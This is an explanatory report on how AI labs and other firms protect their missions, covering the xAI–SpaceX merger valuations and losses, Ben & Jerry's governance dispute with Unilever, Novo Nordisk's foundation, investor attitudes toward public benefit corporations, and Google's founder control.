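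xAI also relied heavily on gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. Opponents have threatened or brought lawsuits accusing it of running turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits. SpaceX says it has since obtained the permits. A company with a legal duty to benefit the environment would have had to consider these objections, though Nevada law might not have required it to act on them.

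X also gave xAI a source of current information and training data for its chatbot, Grok. X's users write about 350 million posts a day.

Investors could also finance xAI's chips without buying its shares. Press reports in October 2025 described a $20 billion plan in which a separate company would buy chips, partly with up to $12.5 billion of debt, and rent them to xAI. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could claim the chips. The plan would keep the debt off xAI's books, but the lenders would take the risk that newer chips would make the collateral almost worthless.

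SpaceX discloses three equipment leases with Valor Equity Partners that match this description. xAI's payments under them total $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director.

### Three deals with Musk on both sides

Each row below starts with an investor who owned 1% of xAI just before the deal.

| Deal | Values used | Who was on both sides | What the 1% became |
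| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI buys X, March 2025 | xAI $80 billion, X $33 billion | Musk, who controlled both | 0.71% of xAI, now including X |
| Tesla joins xAI's $20 billion round, January 2026 | xAI $230 billion | Musk, who ran both and owned about 20% of Tesla | 0.92% of xAI |
| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | xAI $250 billion, SpaceX $1 trillion | Musk, who controlled both | 0.20% of SpaceX |

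Musk announced the values for the first deal himself. He priced X at $45 billion including its debt, about what he paid for Twitter in 2022. Neither company had a market price that outsiders could check. If X's stock had been worth half what he said, a fair exchange would have left the investor with 0.83% instead of 0.71%. Musk had less at stake in the exact price than the other investors because he owned a large part of both companies.

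Tesla's purchase also affected people who had never chosen to invest in AI. The company surprised its shareholders by revealing that it had put $2 billion into xAI preferred stock, Fortune (2026) reported. Shareholders had voted on a nonbinding proposal for such an investment two months earlier. More votes were for it than against, but abstentions kept it from reaching a majority.

The SpaceX deal based xAI's price on its January round, according to the Turkish news site Harici, citing the *Financial Times*. SpaceX raised its own valuation to $1 trillion for the deal, from $800 billion in its last share sale. At the old valuation, xAI's investors would have received about 24% of the combined company instead of 20%. The increase therefore favored SpaceX's existing shareholders, who were also taking on a business that had just lost $6.4 billion in a year.

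Wang, in *SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, reported that xAI's investors would get 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead. Suppose an investor had bought $10 million of xAI stock at that price:

- $10 million ÷ $75.46 is about 132,500 xAI shares.
- 132,500 × 0.1433 is about 18,990 SpaceX shares.
- At SpaceX's price of $527, those were worth about $10 million.
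- In May 2026 SpaceX split each share into five, which left the investor with about 94,900 shares worth roughly $105 each.

Tesla's holding suggests that January's investors paid about $75.46 a share. After the split, Tesla owned 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, worth almost exactly the $2 billion it had invested. The $230 billion valuation therefore probably excluded the $20 billion of new money. January's investors broke even on the exchange, while those who had bought in May 2024 made many times their money.

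The investor now owned part of a rocket and satellite business with an AI division. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, so a Class A holder's percentage of the votes is about a fifth of their percentage of the company. Before the listing, Musk had 85.1% of the votes. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chairman and chief executive. He owns 93.6% of the Class B stock, so he can't be removed without his own votes.

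DeepMind's founders sold to Google, an unrelated company, and could use Facebook's competing interest to negotiate. xAI's minority investors had no comparable rival bid to help them judge whether Musk's price was fair. SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing deals with its directors and large shareholders when it went public, four months after the largest such deal.

The listing finally let investors with no stake in Musk's companies help set the price, though they valued SpaceX as a whole. The sale was slightly smaller than Anthropic's in November. The listing also let xAI's early backers sell their shares once any restrictions ended.

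### What the AI division costs SpaceX

SpaceX's figures for its AI division include X for every period, even before xAI owned it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Spending on data centers and other long-term assets | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

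SpaceX had an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025, but would have had an operating profit of $3.8 billion without the AI division. The division also accounted for about three-quarters of the company's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Starlink, the satellite internet business, is SpaceX's only profitable division.

The division's revenue grew by about $580 million in 2025. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) attributes $365 million of this to subscriptions to X and Grok, $88 million to data licensing and $116 million to advertising. This growth was far too small to pay for the new data centers.

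In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI division. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the income is not guaranteed. If Anthropic stays, most of the division's revenue could come from renting capacity to a competitor rather than from Grok.

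### How SpaceX describes the mission and the risks

SpaceX has merged xAI's aim into its own stated mission, which is now to settle other planets, learn how the universe really works, and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". It presents Grok as a "truth-seeking" model, which it defines as one that uses evidence and logic to pursue what is objectively true. A truthful model would be safer in some ways, but it could still help someone do harm.

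SpaceX says it wants AI to benefit civilization without depleting the Earth's resources, and proposes data centers in orbit as part of the solution. According to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI*, Musk called space-based AI the only viable way to reach meaningful scale. SpaceX hopes to launch the first AI satellites in 2028, but acknowledges that nobody has operated such a system. This is mostly an argument for building more AI and does not address whether people could control it.

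The prospectus is much more concrete about harmful content. SpaceX warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry higher risks of explicit, deceptive or abusive material. Authorities in several countries are investigating allegations that people used the company's AI products to make nonconsensual sexual images and images that sexualized children. SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

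SpaceX defends the two modes as giving users more flexibility and control, and it lists safeguards including automated filters, human reviewers, age controls and labels on some outputs. But it expected the features to create legal trouble and sold them anyway, so it evidently gave customer demand more weight than the risk.

### What changed for safety

SpaceX's purchase of xAI removed very little legal protection, because xAI had given up its benefit corporation status 21 months earlier. Its other promises were voluntary. In May 2024, twelve days after ending the status, xAI and other AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, which a new owner could rewrite as easily as xAI could.

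Outsiders were better off in one respect after xAI became part of SpaceX. xAI had never published the benefit reports Nevada law called for, but SpaceX had to disclose the investigations, the lawsuits and the AI division's losses before it could sell shares to the public. Securities law requires such disclosures to protect investors, but they also gave everyone else more information about xAI than its benefit status had.

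SpaceX also has a business reason to restrain Grok. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts over a dispute with X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. Now that SpaceX owns Grok, X and Starlink, a government angry about Grok could threaten SpaceX's satellite business, which earned $4.4 billion in 2025. This might make SpaceX more careful about scandals that regulators notice, but probably not about dangers that nobody outside the company can see.

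The larger business also makes some commitments harder to keep. About a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, roughly $3.7 billion, came from the US government, more than the AI division's entire revenue. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, it put a contract worth less than 2% of its revenue directly at risk. If SpaceX set similar limits on Grok, it could also put its rocket launch and military satellite business at risk.

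Starlink's profits could in principle pay for a delay if a model proved dangerous, but Musk's pay rewards him for expanding. He will receive about 302 million shares, worth some $32 billion at the February price, if SpaceX meets a series of market-value targets and builds data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Another billion shares depend on market-value targets and a Mars colony of at least a million people.

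Shareholders who want stricter safety rules have little chance of getting them. To put a proposal to a vote, they must have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk held more than 85% of the votes before the listing, so they would have to seek his support.

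## Mission protection at companies outside AI

AI labs have used trusts, foundations and special shares for only a few years, but some older companies have used similar arrangements for decades. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board for more than 20 years after Unilever bought it, then lost all its independent directors in a dispute with its parent. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk replaced most of the company's board in 2025 because it wanted the company to compete harder. Investors have been willing to fund public benefit corporations (PBCs), but no stockholder is known to have used the courts to make one serve its public benefit.

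### What Ben & Jerry's kept in the sale

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker with a long record of political activism, is the closest match to a lab that sells itself to a larger company, as DeepMind did. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, did not want to sell. But the company's public shareholders pressed them to accept an offer nearly 25% above the market price, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000). Unilever (2000) valued the deal at $326 million. Ben & Jerry's had made an operating profit of $13.5 million the year before.

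The founders got unusual terms in return. The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022) submitted to a court in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, set up a board of 11 directors. Unilever named one director and chose the chief executive, who also had a seat. A company called Meadowbrook Lane named two. The other seven, the Class I directors, chose their own successors. Unilever owned all the shares, but it promised to elect the people each group picked and to remove them only if their own group asked.

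The agreement divided decisions between this board and Unilever:

| Decision | Who had the final say |
| --- | --- |
| Priorities of the social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The board could block the chief executive to protect the brand's integrity |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting two directors |
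| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the two sides could not agree |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

Ben & Jerry's also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, an amount that rose with inflation and sales. After ten years, the payments could stop if Unilever reasonably found the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the main recipient, unacceptable.

At an AI lab, a board with the power to block new products could stop the release of a dangerous model. But a parent company with Unilever's powers would still choose the lab's chief executive and set its budget, so it could decide how to divide computing between safety research and building larger models.

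The agreement let two directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, but only over certain promises, mainly about jobs, pay, staying in Vermont and a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses. This right was narrower than people thought at the time. Food Online (2000) reported that the two could sue if Unilever violated the agreement. Directors could also sue over appointments to the board and removals from it. The agreement gave no outsider the right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand.

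### How the arrangement broke down

For two decades this mattered little, and Ben & Jerry's campaigned on many political issues under Unilever's ownership. Then in 2021 it decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The decision became expensive for Unilever, and some of its investors soon sued. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to the brand to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, and Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale, Fortune (2022) reported. The Ben & Jerry's board could block the company's chief executive from licensing the trademark, but Unilever had made this deal itself. The two sides settled that year, and the sale stood.

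Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza, trying to suppress criticism of President Trump and forcing out a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the merger agreement had protected Ben & Jerry's values "in perpetuity" and that it was "profoundly disappointing" to conclude that the company's independence was gone.

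Later that year Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company, Magnum, and kept just under 20% of the new company. New rules then limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum says its changes follow the merger agreement and ordinary governance standards. In September it accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal had already sued both companies for defamation.

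On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's 2024 lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. According to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026), the main reason was that the agreement listed everything the board was allowed to do, and going to court in the company's name was not on the list. The judge acknowledged that this limit was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over $4.5 million of missed payments survive (*Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, Claims Journal, 2026).

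Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation. The foundation had warned in July that it might have to stop operating, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the agreement required. Under the 2000 agreement, the Class I directors choose their own successors, so it is unclear who could properly appoint new ones once none were left.

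The board did far better than DeepMind's ethics board, which is not known to have blocked anything. But it worked mainly while its decisions cost Unilever little, because Unilever controlled the money and the chief executive, and the board could not go to court on the company's behalf. The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025 are stronger in this respect because two attorneys general, who work for neither OpenAI nor its investors, can enforce them.

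An AI lab would probably find it harder than Ben & Jerry's to keep this kind of independence. Ben & Jerry's was profitable and needed little from its owner, while DeepMind depended on Google for hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Courts are also slow, and nearly two years after the second lawsuit began, the judge had only decided which claims could continue. Such a delay is more serious in a dispute over a dangerous model, which could be in use the whole time, than in one over whether an ice cream company may publish a statement.

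### Novo Nordisk's foundation

The nonprofit Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It owns about 28% of the company's capital but has 77% of the votes. It exists to keep the business stable and to support research and humanitarian causes.

In 2025 Novo was losing sales to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its share price was falling. The foundation thought the board had reacted too slowly. Helge Lund, the departing chair, said the board had offered to add a few directors with new skills, but the foundation wanted a bigger change (quoted in DCAT Value Chain Insights, *Novo Nordisk's Chair, Vice Chair, Stepping Down in Board Shake-Up*). Lund and six other directors stepped down at a shareholder meeting on November 14 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo,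 replaced Lund. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that some investors objected to one man holding both posts, but they did not have the votes to stop it.

The dispute ended less than four weeks after it became public. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the legal power to do what it wanted in 2023, but it lost within five days. The outcomes probably differed partly because Novo's foundation was trying to make the company more successful, so employees and suppliers had little reason to resist. The case shows that a foundation with a minority of the capital can control a large company in practice, but not that it could make the company give up profit for safety.

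Sørensen's two posts also resemble OpenAI's arrangement, where nearly all the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. A foundation can act faster when the same people run both, but it then has nobody to judge the company from outside.

Research led by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School suggests that foundations are patient owners. Danish companies owned by foundations tend to survive longer, borrow less and change managers less often than others, and their financial returns have been broadly similar to those of other companies. Some of this may be because founders usually give foundations businesses that are already doing well.

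A drug company can also finance itself conservatively much more easily than an AI lab can. Novo can pay for research from its profits, so its foundation doesn't have to bring in new investors. The OpenAI Foundation can still appoint directors, but its stake shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares. The purpose of Novo's foundation also mostly fits the company's commercial success, while the people protecting an AI lab's mission may have to hold back its best product.

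### Whether investors avoid PBCs

Investors mostly haven't avoided PBCs, even though the form lets directors put a public benefit ahead of profit. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) identified 295 Delaware PBCs that had received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. Together these companies had raised more than $2.5 billion, much of it from ordinary venture firms. Their funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of similar startups, and investment went disproportionately to companies that sell to consumers. The paper concluded that PBC status was probably a secondary consideration for investors, and raised the concern that some companies used it mainly for marketing.

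A larger study, *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), has since compared PBCs directly with other startups, using records of more than 6,000 Delaware PBCs. It found that 11.2% of PBC startups raised venture capital within three years of founding, against 5.6% of ordinary startups. The gap remained after controls for industry, location and founding year. Venture-backed PBCs raised similar amounts to other companies and did at least as well when their investors sold.

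Among companies that converted to public benefit corporations (PBCs) and also raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after their first venture investment. Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so they must have been content with it, even if some founders might have converted their companies only after strong growth gave them more bargaining power than their investors.

The PBC form itself probably doesn't attract the money. Chen and Mezzanotti found that funds with stated social goals were much more likely to back PBCs, and that investment in PBCs fell in states that restricted public pension funds from considering such goals. This pattern fits Anthropic's first round, when Jaan Tallinn and others invested partly because they worried about AI. But it is a poor guide to the later rounds, which were far too large for investors of that kind. Anthropic raised $65 billion in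 May 2026, about 26 times as much as all the companies in the 2021 study combined.

Investors may also tolerate PBC status because it binds a company only loosely. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what the statute adds now that shareholders can abandon the form more easily. Dammann (2024) found that some listed PBCs had made only weak commitments in their charters, and suggested that their lawyers might lack experience with the form. Even people in the industry can lose track of which companies are PBCs. In May 2025, Altman defended OpenAI's plan to become a PBC by naming xAI as another lab with that structure, though xAI had given it up a year earlier.

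### Whether anyone has enforced a public benefit

Several listed companies are PBCs. The insurer Lemonade donates part of its revenue to social causes, and the eyewear company Warby Parker gives away glasses. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, was already listed and profitable when its stockholders voted to make it a PBC in 2021. None of these companies has had to choose publicly between its public benefit and a large part of its profit. Donations and free glasses also help win customers, so they are weak evidence of whether a PBC would withhold its most profitable product.

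Courts have also given little guidance. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no Delaware court had ruled on PBC directors' duties until July 29, 2026, 13 years after Delaware introduced the form. The stockholders' complaint in that case was about their financial interests.

MPower Financing, which makes student loans, was close to breaching the terms of its own debt. Two of its lenders already held about 25% of its stock. They offered new financing that would let them convert debt into shares at a steep discount and end up with nearly 85% of the stock. A committee of independent directors accepted the offer after a limited search for alternatives, although some stockholders objected and asked for a vote (Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties*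 (2026)).

The stockholders argued only that the directors should have looked harder for a better deal. They did not address the public benefit or the people the company affects. The court dismissed the lawsuit, holding that the *Revlon* duty to get stockholders the best price does not apply to directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because the law requires them to balance other interests too. It left open whether judges should examine the sale of a PBC more closely than an ordinary decision.

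This is good news for a lab's directors who want to turn down a high bid from a buyer they distrust. But the ruling would protect them just as well if they were short of cash and handed control to a supplier. Such a deal can also weaken other stockholders' right to sue, because in an unlisted PBC they need 2% of the shares to bring a case over the balance. With MPower's approximate figures, once the lenders have converted their debt:

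- The other stockholders' combined share falls from 75% to 15%.
- A stockholder who had 10% is left with 10% × 15 ÷ 75 = 2%, just enough to sue alone.
- A stockholder who had 5% is left with 1% and needs allies.

### Founder control and Google's motto

Anthropic's founders hold more than half the general vote through one special share. Google's founders also kept control when their company went public in 2004, so its record since then shows how well such control protects a company's stated values.

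Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held shares with ten votes each, while the public got shares with one vote each. They told investors in the prospectus that this would let the company think about the long term. Under the heading "Don't Be Evil", they wrote that Google would do good things for the world even if it had to give up some short-term gains.

The founders still had most of the votes two decades later, but the motto was never binding. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Outside shareholders could not have forced this, because Page and Brin could outvote them, so the two founders evidently chose not to keep the pledge. Employees had done more than the voting structure to hold Google to its stated values in 2018, when they protested until it gave up a military contract.

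Anthropic's mission has more legal force than a motto, but Google had an easier start. Google was already profitable in 2004 and sold about $1.7 billion of stock in its offering, while Anthropic sold about 70 times as much. Google's finances allowed its founders to be patient for years. Anthropic's founders have the votes to do the same, but their company has much higher expenses.
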